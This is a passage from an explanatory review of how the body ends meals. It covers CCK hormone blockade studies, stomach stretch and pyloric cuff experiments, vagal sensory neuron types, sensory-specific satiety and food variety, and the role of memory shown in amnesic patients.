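Suppose a monkey normally eats 100 grams and waits 100 minutes, but with the drug it eats 150 grams and waits 120 minutes. Its ratio falls from 1 to 0.8 minutes per gram. The ratio also fell in the experiment, so each gram of food suppressed eating for less time when the receptor was blocked. A drug that blocks the type B receptor had no significant effect on intake or meal patterns.

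This is good evidence against nausea as the full explanation, because the experimenters added no CCK and the monkeys ate more when its action was blocked. It also gives some idea of how much one channel contributes. Blocking CCK raised intake by about half at most, whereas draining food from the stomach nearly tripled it in the 1981 experiment. This comparison is rough, because the tests used different foods and lasted different lengths of time. The monkeys on devazepide still stopped eating, so other signals could end the meal without CCK. Animals that lack the receptor from birth may adapt to the loss, but these monkeys had no time to do so.

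Blocking the receptor throughout the body also blocks the effects of CCK from outside the gut. Ritter (2004), in *Increased food intake and CCK receptor antagonists*, points out that neurons in many parts of the brain make CCK. Devazepide makes rats eat more even after their vagus nerve has been cut or their sensory fibres have been destroyed with capsaicin. The drugs also enlarge meals of foods that do not raise CCK in the blood. Hormone that acts close to its source might not show up in a blood sample, but this would not explain the result in rats with damaged nerves. Ritter concludes that CCK from outside the gut probably contributes to satiety. Some of the extra eating in Moran's monkeys may therefore come from blocking CCK in the brain, in which case the intestinal signal accounts for less than 47 per cent.

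### Trials in people

The first human results were contradictory. Sturdevant and Goetz (1976), in *Cholecystokinin both stimulates and inhibits human food intake*, found that a rapid injection of CCK into a vein reduced eating, while a slow infusion, at a dose that reproduced the hormone's normal digestive effects, increased it. Researchers at the time had no reliable way to measure CCK in the blood, so they could not check whether a dose matched the amount a meal releases.

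Better measurements later supported the view that cholecystokinin inhibits eating. *Cholecystokinin is a Satiety Hormone in Humans at Physiological Post-Prandial Plasma Concentrations* reports on six healthy people who received CCK-8 or salt solution before a test meal. The CCK-8 infusion raised their CCK from 0.45 to 7.28 picomoles per litre, within the normal range after a meal. They then ate 5,092 kJ, about a fifth less than the 6,418 kJ they ate after salt solution. *Satiety effects of cholecystokinin in humans* (1994) describes a trial with 32 people, in which an hour-long infusion producing similarly normal levels lowered their ratings of hunger and desire to eat.

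Lieverse and colleagues combined stimulation with blockade in ten lean volunteers. A tube delivered a small amount of fat, 6 grams an hour, into the duodenum, starting 90 minutes before a lunch of cheese sandwiches. On one day the volunteers also received loxiglumide, which blocks the CCK1 receptor, and on another they received salt solution instead of both the fat and the drug.

| Infused into the duodenum | CCK1 receptor | Food eaten at lunch | CCK in the blood before lunch |
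|---|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Working | 269 g | Unchanged |
| Fat | Working | 206 g | 4.8 pmol/l |
| Fat | Blocked | 245 g | About 16 pmol/l |

Fat reduced lunch by 24 per cent, but by only 9 per cent when loxiglumide blocked the receptor, though none of the differences in food eaten was statistically significant. The sandwiches held 3.33 kcal per gram, so the 63-gram drop after fat alone amounts to about 210 kcal, while the volunteers had received only about 80 kcal of fat by the time lunch began. If the effect is real, a little fat in the intestine can reduce the energy eaten at a meal by more than the fat itself supplies. The ratings gave firmer evidence. The volunteers felt fuller after fat and chose fewer fatty items from a list of foods, and loxiglumide reversed both effects.

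An earlier trial by Drewe and colleagues used six times as much fat, 36 grams an hour. The fat reduced eating, but loxiglumide did not reverse this effect. Lieverse and colleagues suspect that so much fat disturbed the movements of the gut and hid CCK's contribution. Alternatively, a large amount of fat may activate other satiety signals strongly enough to end the meal without CCK. In either case, CCK matters most when little fat has reached the intestine.

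Lieverse and colleagues also note that loxiglumide given alone had no effect on how much people ate, a weaker result than the one in monkeys. Although the infusions show that normal levels of CCK can reduce how much people eat at a meal, the blockade studies do not show that people need CCK to stop eating at an ordinary meal.

### What the CCK signal can miss

Carbohydrate releases little CCK, so a person can take in a lot of energy from a sugary drink or plain white bread while this signal stays weak. Other signals may partly compensate. Lieverse and colleagues report that glucose in the duodenum reduced eating in pigs even when a drug blocked the CCK1 receptor. Some sugars may act partly through this receptor, though. Ritter describes experiments in which maltose and maltotriose reduced eating without a detectable release of CCK, yet blocking the receptor weakened their effect.

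The sensor can also respond when there is no energy to detect. In the mice with light-sensitive gut cells, the sweetener sucralose activated the vagus nerve through the same CCK-labelled cells as sugar did. The cells and the nerve were working normally, so the signal was misleading rather than lost. The experiment measured nerve activity and did not test whether this signal affects meal size.

Obesity does not always weaken the response to CCK. Woods and colleagues gave CCK to genetically obese Zucker rats and their lean littermates, and most doses reduced meals by the same percentage in both groups. There was a hint of a difference only at the highest dose, which reduced meals by 57 per cent in the obese rats and 75 per cent in the lean ones. *The Role of the Autonomic Nervous System in the Pathophysiology of Obesity* reports that obese people have higher CCK levels, both before eating and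 after a fatty meal, so a shortage of the hormone is unlikely to explain why they overeat. They may respond to it less, but blood levels alone cannot show that.

Smith and Gibbs still describe CCK as an unproven treatment for obesity. *Cholecystokinin persistently suppresses meal size but not food intake in free-feeding rats* reports that giving rats CCK at every meal for six days made their meals smaller but did not reduce their total food intake.

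## Stretch signals from the stomach, from 1978

Stretch of the stomach wall is one signal that might end a meal without CCK. From 1978 on, researchers disputed whether the stomach senses only how full it is or also what it contains. The answer affects how well the stomach and the intestine can correct each other's errors.

### Stretch and tension in the stomach wall

Vagal afferents have several kinds of ending in the stomach. *Gastrointestinal Vagal Afferents and Food Intake* (Page, 2021) describes intraganglionic laminar endings as flat, leaf-like structures around the clusters of nerve cells in the muscle wall. Intramuscular arrays run parallel to the muscle fibres, while mucosal endings lie in the inner lining and respond when food particles stroke it. The feeling of fullness seems to come from the muscle. *The Phantom Satiation Hypothesis of Bariatric Surgery* (Gautron, 2021) cites studies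 from as early as 1911 of people with surgical openings into the gut. These people felt distension when experimenters deformed the muscle layer but not when they deformed the lining.

Laminar endings probably detect force directly. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* reports that vagal fibres in the oesophagus respond to stretch within about 6 milliseconds and do not need another cell to release a transmitter first. Stretching activated the fibres at spots close to laminar endings. The stomach can therefore signal volume at once, whereas the CCK response to fat has to wait for digestion.

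Stretch is the lengthening of the muscle, and tension is the force in it. Page explains that laminar endings respond to tension, and that researchers have proposed intramuscular arrays as the sensors for stretch. The difference matters at the start of a meal, when a reflex through the vagus nerve relaxes the stomach. Clarke, Page and Eldeghaidy (2024), in *The gut–brain axis in appetite, satiety, food intake, and eating behavior*, report that pressure in the human stomach first drops and then gradually recovers as the meal goes on. A thin-walled sphere is a crude model of the stomach, but it shows why this delays the signal:

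wall tension ∝ pressure × radius

If the stomach's radius grows by 25 per cent, which almost doubles its volume, while relaxation lowers the pressure by 40 per cent, tension falls to 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 of its starting value. The nerve endings then respond less even though the stomach is fuller. Once the wall stops relaxing, further food increases both pressure and radius, so tension rises.

In some people with functional dyspepsia, a form of chronic indigestion, the stomach relaxes poorly. Clarke and colleagues report that these patients feel full early and lose weight, as the model predicts. However, their tension endings may also be more sensitive than usual, so poor relaxation may not be the only cause.

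Sensitivity varies in healthy animals too. Page reports that the endings respond less to stretch after a fast, and that in mice they are least sensitive at night, when the animals eat their largest meals. In mice made obese by diet, this daily rhythm is disrupted, and returning them to normal food does not simply restore it. Hormones may contribute to such changes. *Emerging Role of Taste Receptors, Entero-Endocrine Cells in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that ghrelin, a stomach hormone that increases appetite, makes the endings less sensitive in ferrets and mice. The same volume of food can therefore produce a stronger or weaker signal. Lower sensitivity after a fast would allow a hungry animal to eat a larger meal, though no one has shown how much of the increase in meal size it explains.

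### Closing the outlet of the stomach

Food drains out of the stomach during sham feeding, so this method cannot show what a full stomach senses. To study that, researchers used a pyloric cuff, an inflatable ring around the pylorus, the stomach's outlet to the duodenum. Inflating the cuff traps food in the stomach. If trapped nutrients reduce eating more than the same volume of salt solution does, the stomach must be able to sense nutrients. If nutrients have an extra effect only when the cuff is open, the sensors responsible are probably beyond the pylorus.

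In *The stomach signals satiety* (1978), Deutsch and colleagues fitted rats with cuffs and stomach tubes. A valve kept the pressure in the stomach from rising above its level at normal satiety. After 12 hours without food, the rats drank the same amount whether or not the cuff was inflated. With the same set-up, they could overdrink after 12 hours without water, so a full stomach had not made further drinking impossible.

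When the experimenters withdrew 10 ml of milk from the closed stomach, the rats drank more to make up for it. The rats also compensated for milk that escaped into the duodenum, which suggests that milk had less effect on their drinking once it left the stomach. The experiment was good evidence for a satiety signal from the stomach, but it did not show whether the stomach was sensing volume or nutrients, since withdrawing milk removes both. By 1980 Deutsch had interpreted his experiments as evidence that the stomach senses nutrients.

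Phillips and Powley (1996), in *Gastric volume rather than nutrient content inhibits food intake*, used the cuff again to separate the effects of volume and nutrients. They put a measured load into each rat's stomach through a tube, then recorded how much liquid food the rat drank in 30 minutes. A normal meal in this test was about 5 ml. With the cuff closed, even 2.5 ml of salt solution reduced the meal, and loads of 5, 7.5 and 10 ml each reduced it further.

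They then varied the concentration of the food. With the cuff closed, rats drank the same volume at every concentration, so a rat on half-strength food took in half the energy. Adolph's rats had eaten more when he diluted their food, but their food could pass into the intestine.

The most direct test compared 5 ml loads of salt solution, a mixed liquid diet and several sugars. With the cuff closed, none of the nutrient loads, which supplied 2 to 8 kcal, reduced eating more than salt solution did. With the cuff open, all of them except fructose did. This is strong evidence that the rat's stomach senses volume and that nutrients act beyond it. It also offers a simpler explanation for the extra drinking in 1978, since the rats may have been replacing volume. However, the loads did not include pure fat or pure protein, so the experiments don't show whether the stomach can sense either one alone.

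The rats with closed cuffs show how a working sensor can mislead. Their stomach endings still responded to volume, but volume no longer predicted energy once the experimenters changed the concentration of the food. Opening the cuff let the stomach's contents reach a second sensor, in the intestine, which could distinguish most of the sugars from salt water. This protection was incomplete, because the intestine did not correct the stomach's error for fructose. A 5 ml load of 40 per cent fructose supplies about 8 kcal, but over half an hour it reduced eating no more than the same volume of salt solution.

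Volume also seems to dominate the early response in people. In *The Sum of Its Parts* (2014), Spetter, de Graaf and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 men while a pump delivered 500 ml of chocolate milk or thickened water through a tube into the stomach. The milk supplied 1,770 kJ and the water none, but both increased activity in the hypothalamus and several other regions, and the increases did not detectably differ. In the next 20 minutes, the putamen, a region involved in reward, was more active after water than after milk. The nutrients may therefore have begun to affect the response once more milk had reached the intestine, although they could have had an effect from the start that was too small to detect in 14 men.

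*Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* concludes that gastric distension, more than nutrients, ends meals in mice. The cuff experiments do not support such a strong ranking in rats. They show that the stomach's contribution comes from volume, but also that most nutrients reduce eating further when they can reach the intestine, as they do in any normal meal.

### Balloons in the human stomach

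A balloon stretches the stomach without supplying nutrients, so researchers can use it to test the effect of volume in people. Page describes experiments in which an air-filled bag in the upper stomach reduced hunger and caused a pressure-like feeling of fullness. When researchers filled a bag with 400 to 800 ml of water, people ate less, and larger volumes reduced eating more.

Clarke and colleagues report that a gastric balloon reduced eating in rats for up to four hours. The effect depends on the vagus nerve, since cutting the nerve on both sides below the diaphragm can eliminate the effect of stomach distension, according to *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways*.

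A stomach balloon may make people stop eating partly because it is unpleasant. Iba and colleagues describe a group of neurons in the pons of mice that gastric distension activates through the NTS. Activity in these neurons reduces eating but also causes aversion.

Ordinary drinks avoid this problem, but they also send nutrients into the intestine, so these studies do not isolate the effect of volume. Page reports that after people drank 350 ml of glucose solution, their fullness was directly related to the volume in the antrum, the lower part of the stomach. After a drink of mixed nutrients, people with more in the antrum ate less at the next meal. Both findings are correlations.

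Doctors use balloons to treat obesity. In a randomized trial that Clarke and colleagues describe, people who received a balloon and a lifestyle programme lost 10.2 per cent of their weight, while those who received only the programme lost 3.3 per cent. The balloon also slowed stomach emptying, so a meal probably added to the stretch for longer. Another procedure, endoscopic sleeve gastroplasty, makes the stomach smaller, so less food is needed to stretch it. In a separate trial, patients who had this procedure and a lifestyle programme lost 13.6 per cent of their weight, compared with 0.8 per cent for the programme alone.

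Iba and colleagues add capsules of hydrogel, a material that absorbs water and swells in the stomach. Like a gastric balloon, the capsules deliberately trigger a healthy stretch sensor with volume that isn't food. The benefit may fade if the stomach adapts to that volume.

Evidence on stomach capacity suggests that some adaptation is possible. *Recent advances in the physiology of eating* reports that obese people who binged had a larger stomach capacity than those who did not, whose capacity was similar to that of people of normal weight. Large meals could have enlarged the bingers' stomachs, or larger stomachs could have allowed larger meals. The first explanation has some support from an experiment in which obese people's stomach capacity decreased after four weeks on a liquid diet of 600 kcal a day.

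If capacity grows with the volume a stomach regularly holds, a balloon left in place might gradually produce less tension. These studies measured capacity in people without balloons, so they did not test this. The weight loss in the balloon trial suggests that any adaptation did not cancel all of the treatment's effect, but final weights cannot show whether the effect was weakening by the end.

### Identifying the stretch-sensing neurons

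Genetic methods let researchers activate one kind of nerve fibre at a time, whereas cutting the vagus or inflating a balloon affects many kinds at once. According to Harvard Medical School, the Liberles laboratory separated two groups of vagal neurons in mice by the receptor genes they express. Neurons with the GLP1R gene mainly innervate the stomach, while neurons with the GPR65 gene innervate the lining of the intestine near the pylorus.

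*Reappraising the role of the vagus nerve in GLP‐1‐mediated regulation of eating* reports that most of these neurons end in the stomach, where their endings have the form typical of stretch sensors. Researchers had expected them to end near the cells that release GLP-1, because GLP1R encodes its receptor.

Bai, Mesgarzadeh and colleagues extended this map in *Genetic identification of vagal sensory neurons that control feeding* (2019). They injected dye into different abdominal organs of mice, collected the vagal neurons that took it up, and measured which genes were active in each. The 395 neurons they analysed fell into 12 types. Dyes injected at two sites labelled the same neuron in only 3 to 17 per cent of cases, so different regions of the gut, including the stomach and the intestine, have largely separate sensory fibres.

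Bai and colleagues then made four groups of neurons sensitive to light or to a drug, activated each group and measured how much the mice ate. They also recorded the activity of AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger.

| Marker gene | Main ending and location | Eating after activation | AgRP hunger neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glp1r | Laminar endings, stomach | Partly reduced | Brief inhibition |
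| Oxtr | Laminar endings, intestine | Greatly reduced | Lasting inhibition |
| Gpr65 | Mucosal endings, stomach and intestine | No change | No change |
| Vip | Mucosal endings, intestine | No change | No change |

The strongest effect came from stretch sensors in the intestine, which earlier research had largely neglected. Mice neither sought nor avoided the place where light activated any of these neurons, which is evidence that discomfort did not cause the effect. The weak effect of the stomach neurons was unexpected, given how well balloons in the stomach suppress eating. Bai and colleagues suggest that artificial activation may have been less intense than real distension, or may have triggered reflexes that weakened its effect.

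The researchers also filled different parts of the gut with 0.5 ml of liquid. Methylcellulose, a thick solution without nutritional value, stayed in the stomach and did not reduce eating. Concentrated salt solution and mannitol, a sugar alcohol, increased the fluid in the intestine and did reduce eating. An injection of the salt solution under the skin had no effect, so dehydration was not the cause. In mice, mannitol inhibited the hunger neurons even when a tube delivered it to the duodenum, bypassing the stomach.

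These results challenge the common view, found for example on Encyclopedia.pub, that satiation depends purely on volume in the stomach and purely on nutrients in the intestine. The intestine evidently responds to volume as well. A concentrated but energy-free liquid can trigger satiety signals there, just as a balloon does in the stomach.

The methylcellulose result is hard to reconcile with the cuff experiments, in which 2.5 ml of salt solution in the stomach was enough to reduce a rat's meal. Perhaps the mouse stomach relaxed around the thick liquid and its tension rose very little, but Bai and colleagues did not measure tension. It is too early to conclude that stomach stretch matters little. *Gut-brain communication by distinct sensory neurons differently controls feeding and glucose metabolism* reports experiments that both activated and inhibited vagal neurons in mice. The experiments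 linked the GLP1R neurons to the ending of meals and showed that normal feeding did not require the GPR65 neurons. Gautron adds that mutant mice without vagal stretch sensors eat larger meals.

The lack of effect from the mucosal endings is also puzzling, because the Vip neurons had the highest activity of the CCK1 receptor gene. CCK may instead reduce eating through other fibres. The stretch-sensing neurons of the stomach and intestine carry the receptor too, so CCK could act by changing their response to a full gut.

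### Combining stretch with nutrients and CCK

The feeling of having eaten a meal seems to require both stretch and nutrients. Iba and colleagues describe an experiment by Feinle and colleagues in which a balloon in the stomach produced only a feeling of pressure. When the experimenters also infused fat or carbohydrate into the duodenum, the feeling changed to the fullness of a meal. The nutrients alone did not produce this fullness. Consistent with this, Gautron notes that patients who receive their nutrients through a vein often complain of feeling less satisfied than after eating, although they also miss the taste of food.

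These reports concern the quality of a sensation, and a feeling can change without a matching change in how much someone eats. For food intake, the question is whether the effects of two signals merely add up or whether one strengthens the other. If M is the size of a meal, the interaction is:

interaction = M(stretch only) + M(CCK only) − M(neither) − M(both)

An interaction of zero means that the two signals together reduce eating by the sum of their separate reductions, and a positive value means that they reduce it by more. Suppose a normal meal is 500 grams and either signal alone reduces it to 450. Addition predicts a meal of 400 grams with both. If people eat only 350, the interaction is 450 + 450 − 500 − 350 = 50 grams.

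In *Microstructural analysis of synergistic interactions in the control of meal size*, Moran and Schwartz (1995) compared a high dose of a CCK-like drug with a low dose plus salt solution in the stomach. Animals drank the same amount of liquid food over 30 minutes in both cases, so stomach volume could substitute for part of the drug. But their licking patterns differed, which suggests that the two treatments reduced eating in different ways. The equal intake does not by itself show that the two signals together do more than the sum of their separate effects, because signals that simply add up could also replace each other.

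FoodNavigator's *New light cast on food intake* (2003) describes a human trial that directly tested the interaction between CCK and 300 ml of gastric distension. The combination significantly reduced how much men and women ate when analysed together, while distension alone did not. But the interaction was not statistically significant in men, women or the whole group. The researchers still concluded that distension probably explains why CCK has a stronger effect during a meal. Their intake data can neither confirm this nor rule it out. The combination could reach significance when distension alone did not even if the two effects only add up, and a small trial could miss a real interaction.

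Even a clear interaction between stretch and CCK would not show where it occurs. Suppose eating falls only when the total signal passes 10 units, and stretch and CCK each supply 7. Neither would reduce eating alone, but together they would, because they supply 14. Intake would then show a strong interaction even though the signals had simply added up in the brain.

Recordings from nerves and the brain give better evidence that CCK changes the response to stretch. *Within meal gut feedback signaling* (2001) reports that CCK alters how stretch-sensitive vagal fibres respond to loads in the stomach and duodenum. Bai and colleagues found that a dose of CCK too low to inhibit the hunger neurons by itself strengthened the inhibition from gut distension. These results favour an interaction stronger than simple addition in the nervous system, but the human trial leaves open whether the same is true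 of the effect on meal size.

CCK could also increase stretch by slowing stomach emptying, although experiments with sham-fed rats had shown that its effect on eating does not depend wholly on this. Conover (1988) found that CCK-8 given 15 minutes before a test still reduced eating, even though it no longer slowed emptying. A dose of secretin that slowed emptying as much as an effective dose of CCK-8 did not significantly reduce eating. Slower emptying is therefore not always enough to reduce a meal, though it may add to CCK's effect when food is already in the stomach.

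Stretch also affects hormones. Iba and colleagues gave mice carbonated water containing pectin, a fibre, which expanded in stomach acid and briefly distended the stomach and intestine. GLP-1 in their blood rose, and the mice ate less, partly because GLP-1 acted on the vagus nerve. A drink that supplied mainly volume therefore raised a hormone that normally rises with nutrients. If the brain treated stretch and GLP-1 as independent measures of a meal, their agreement would make the drink seem more nourishing than it was.

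## Sensory-specific satiety, from 1981

Stomach stretch and gut hormones reduce eating in general, but a person who has had enough of one food will often still eat another. Sensory-specific satiety is the drop in liking and appetite for a food just eaten, relative to foods not eaten. It depends mainly on the food's taste, smell, texture and appearance, which the eater senses from the first mouthful.

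In 1956 the French physiologist Jacques Le Magnen gave rats the same food with different odours added in turn, and they ate more than when the odour stayed the same. Nutrients could not explain the extra eating, since only the odour changed. Le Magnen coined the term "sensory-specific satiety" in 1967, when describing an older experiment by P. T. Young in which rats that had just eaten one food preferred it less. Barbara Rolls, whose experiments at Oxford established the effect in people, recounts this history in an interview with Hetherington (2020), *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*. Rolls adds that "satiation" would be more accurate, because the effect helps to end a meal, but most researchers keep the old name.

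### How researchers measure it

People taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they have had enough, and then rate them all again. The size of the effect is:

sensory-specific satiety = drop in rating of the eaten food − average drop in ratings of the uneaten foods

Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, used this method with 32 students and eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, raisins and white bread. The students rated pleasantness from −2 to +2, and each ate one of the foods for lunch. Two minutes after lunch, ratings had dropped by 0.97 points for the eaten food and 0.27 for the uneaten foods, a difference of 0.70. After 20 minutes the difference was 0.57. It appeared for every food except roast beef, which the students still enjoyed after eating their fill.

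A second experiment tested whether these ratings matter for how much people eat. Twenty-four students had a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, then an unexpected second course. Those given the other food ate 2,937 kJ of it, while those given the same food again ate 1,394 kJ. The two foods had similar energy densities, so the difference reflects the amount eaten. Even the students given the same food ate a good deal more of it, minutes after choosing to stop.

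The more a student's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it the student ate in the second course, with a correlation of 0.68. But this correlation pools students who got the same food with students who got a different one. Because these groups differed in both liking and intake, the correlation could appear even if liking did not predict intake within either group.

People seemed to eat a food until it no longer tasted pleasant, rather than until it tasted bad. Foods that began with ratings of about 0.8 to 1.1 points ended close to zero.

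### Variety within a meal

If liking falls mainly for the food being eaten, people should eat more when the food changes during the meal. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982) and *Effects of Food Quality, Quantity, and Variety on Intake* (Rolls, 1995) summarize tests of this prediction. The 1995 paper includes a 1984 study of a four-course meal.

| What changed during the meal | Compared with | Extra eating |
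|---|---|---|
| Four courses, very different in taste, texture and nutrients | One of the foods throughout | 60% |
| Four sandwich fillings | One filling | 33% |
| Three yogurts differing in flavour, texture and colour | The favourite yogurt | 20% |
| Cream cheese flavoured with salt, curry, or lemon and saccharin | The favourite flavour | 15% |
| Three shapes of pasta | The favourite shape | About 15% |
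| Three fruit yogurts that looked and felt the same | The favourite flavour | None |
| Orange, mint and coffee chocolates | Each flavour alone | None |
| Four colours of sugar-coated chocolates | The favourite colour | None |

In general, the more the foods differed, the more people ate. The yogurt, cream cheese and pasta tests compared varied meals with a favourite food, which rules out the possibility that people ate more simply because the varied meal included something they liked better. A change in liking does not always change intake. Children who ate sweets of one colour came to like that colour less than the others, yet they ate no more when the colours varied.

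Embling, Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal*, combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies. The average effect, Hedges' g, was 0.405 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.259 to 0.552). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if lunches had a standard deviation of 800 kJ, this effect would be about 320 kJ.

Results varied widely between studies. The I² of 84 per cent means that most of this variation was not due to chance, and neither the type of food nor participants' age, sex or weight explained it. Embling and colleagues also judged the risk of bias to be high across the studies. Some of the variation may come from their broad definition of variety. In one study, 56 older adults ate more when the same lunch came with gravy, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers did not count the gravy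 itself. The evidence that variety increases intake is good, but the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular meal.

Most of these experiments lasted for one meal, but the effect can persist in rats. Rolls recalls in the interview that rats offered chow with crackers, biscuits and chocolate ate more than rats offered chow with only one of these energy-dense foods. The difference lasted for all seven weeks of the study, and the rats on the varied diet gained more weight. Embling and colleagues cite growing evidence that eating a wider variety of foods other than fruit and vegetables is associated with higher body weight and more body fat in people.

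Monotony can also reduce liking over much longer periods. In *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, Rolls and de Waal (1985) reported evidence from an Ethiopian refugee camp of a lasting form of the effect. Rolls describes studies of military rations in which people who had repeatedly eaten canned meats still disliked them three to six months later, although liking for bread, coffee and desserts did not fall.

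### Why liking falls

In the early 1970s Michel Cabanac proposed that a food becomes less pleasant when the body needs its nutrients less. He had found that a dose of glucose made sugar solutions, but not salty ones, less pleasant. The change peaked after about 45 minutes. It also occurred when a tube delivered the glucose to the stomach or duodenum, but not when people swished a sugar solution in their mouths and spat it out. This is good evidence that signals from beyond the mouth can change how pleasant food tastes.

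Sensory-specific satiety has a different time course. Rolls says in the interview that it is greatest two minutes after eating, when the body has absorbed little of the meal. Gut signals could still be involved, since food can reach the duodenum before a meal ends, as it did in the monkeys that Gibbs and colleagues X-rayed. A stronger argument against a gut origin is that the effect differs between foods with similar nutrients, which stretch and CCK would not easily explain.

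Nutrients are not necessary for sensory-specific satiety, although they may add to it. Rolls and colleagues tested a low-energy orange drink and a low-energy meat-flavoured soup, and found that drinking either one made it less pleasant but had little effect on the pleasantness of the other. In another laboratory's experiment, the sweetener cyclamate reduced the pleasantness of sugar solutions almost as much as glucose did.

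The mechanism may be habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. The 1981 experiments could not rule this out, although the students could evidently still taste the food they had eaten. Mower and colleagues found that some odours became less pleasant after a meal but no less intense, which suggests that the change affects the value of a sensation more than its strength. Embling and colleagues describe an experiment by Hetherington and colleagues that provides some support for habituation. The experimenters interrupted a meal and had people taste another food. Afterwards people rated the original food more favourably and ate more than when the interruption involved the same food. A response that recovers after a new stimulus is a standard sign of habituation.

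Habituation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rolls says in the interview that people with anorexia nervosa showed the largest change in liking although they ate little, while people with bulimia nervosa showed a smaller change than controls who ate similar amounts. These differences are hard to explain by exposure alone. Rolls concludes that a lifetime of learning about foods also contributes.

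Recordings from single neurons in monkeys showed a similar effect and prompted the human experiments. Rolls and colleagues describe a neuron near the hypothalamus that responded when a hungry monkey saw a syringe of sugar solution. As the monkey drank, the response faded, and eventually the monkey refused the solution. The neuron then responded strongly to a peanut, which the monkey ate. Later recordings showed a similar pattern in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps represent the value of rewards. Neurons there responded less to the smell of a food after the animal had eaten it to satiety, but their responses to other foods declined much less.

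These neurons still respond to the new food, so they are not simply fatigued. The recordings do not show where the decline begins, because it may start in cells earlier in the pathway. They also do not show whether the decline causes the monkey to refuse the food it has been eating or only accompanies the refusal.

### A new food restores appetite

Because the signal follows exposure to a food's sensory qualities, it may not reflect how much energy the food contains. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* reports an experiment in which people rated a liquid food before and after drinking different versions of it. Doubling the volume without adding energy strengthened the effect, while doubling the energy without adding volume did not. The larger drink gave people more exposure to the flavour but also stretched the stomach more, and the experiment did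 not separate these explanations. If stretch contributes, the sensory and stomach signals are less independent than they seem, and a concentrated food can weaken both.

Changing the food is the second way to distort the signal. Suppose that liking for a food falls steadily with each gram eaten, that eating one food does not affect liking for the others, and that nothing else limits eating, so people stop only when nothing on offer tastes pleasant. A meal of four equally liked foods would then be four times as large as a meal of one. The four-course meal in the 1984 study was only 1.6 times as large.

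Part of the gap comes from spillover between similar foods. Students who had eaten sausages also liked chicken a little less, and Rolls reports that eating one savoury food reduces the appeal of other savoury foods but not of sweet ones. Signals from the stomach and intestine probably explain some of the rest, because they do not reset with each course. Habits about how much to eat at lunch may also contribute.

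*Volume and variety* (2006) reports an experiment on whether a fuller stomach weakens the effect of variety. People had a low or high volume of soup before a lunch with one filling or several. Variety raised intake by 14 per cent, from 2,062 to 2,344 kJ, whatever the volume of soup. But the extra soup did not reduce how much people ate at lunch, so the experiment cannot show whether a strong stretch signal would have weakened the effect of variety.

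Whether this blind spot is a failure depends on the goal. Rolls and colleagues suggest that the fall in liking helps people eat a range of foods, and so get a range of nutrients. Renewed appetite for a different food serves that goal. It becomes a problem when the goal is to limit energy intake and the variety comes from energy-dense foods, or from flavours added to nearly identical ones, as in many processed foods.

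### Sugar appetite in sated mice

Escaping a decline in liking may not be the only reason dessert appeals after a meal. In *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025) studied hypothalamic neurons that make pro-opiomelanocortin (POMC), a protein that cells cut into several signalling molecules. These neurons promote satiety through the melanocortin-4 receptor, but in fed mice they also promoted appetite for sugar.

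The second effect uses a different pathway. Some POMC neurons extend to the paraventricular thalamus, a region near the middle of the brain, where they inhibit other neurons through mu-opioid receptors, the type morphine acts on. Eating sugar strongly activated this pathway, especially when the mice were sated. When the researchers inhibited it, sated mice ate less of a high-sugar diet.

Sensory-specific satiety lowers the appeal of what an animal has just eaten, leaving other foods relatively attractive, whereas the opioid pathway increases the appeal of one kind of food. The pathway also complicates the idea that more activity in a satiety channel always means less eating, because the same population of neurons can restrain meals in general while encouraging the animal to eat sugar.

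The experiment does not show how much the pathway adds to human meals. Henning Fenselau, who led the study, says in a release from Max Planck Neuroscience that existing drugs that block opioid receptors cause less weight loss than appetite-suppressing injections. He suggests combining the two but says this needs further research.

### Memory of the last meal

Remembering a recent meal also helps to delay the next one. NDTV's *Why we eat too much* describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin with two patients whose amnesia was so severe that they could recall almost nothing from more than a minute earlier. On three occasions each, he offered them a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first, and they readily ate it. When he offered a third after the same interval, they usually began that too.

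Higgs, Williamson and colleagues (2008), in *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals*, tested whether patients with amnesia tended to eat repeated meals because they had lost sensory-specific satiety, so that even a food they had just eaten seemed new. The patients' preference for a recently eaten food fell in the usual way, although they could not remember eating it. Sensory-specific satiety therefore does not require conscious memory of the meal, and it is not enough to prevent another one.

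The patients' stomachs and intestines had presumably responded to the first lunch too. If so, stretch, gut hormones and sensory-specific satiety did not stop them from starting again within half an hour. These signals may still have had some effect, since the patients did not always start a third lunch. The cases do not show that people need memory to end a meal, because people often stop when they finish their portion. Memory seems to matter more for satiety after the meal than for satiation during it.

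That conclusion assumes the patients had lost only memory. The best-known amnesic patient, Henry Molaison, lost parts of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* reports that he rated his hunger and fullness on a 100-point scale before and after meals for six days. His ratings stayed near 50, while all eight people in the comparison group felt fuller after eating. He also never complained of hunger when testing ran past a mealtime, and forgetting a meal would not explain that.

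He may therefore have had trouble sensing or interpreting the state of his body. *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet* notes that researchers first blamed damage to his amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Later, animals with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, had trouble distinguishing hunger from satiety even when their amygdala was intact. *Mind over platter* links the two problems by proposing that a person who cannot attribute gut sensations to a particular meal remains hungry. On this view, losing memory also weakens the effect of signals that still arrive, so the amnesia cases do not isolate what memory contributes.

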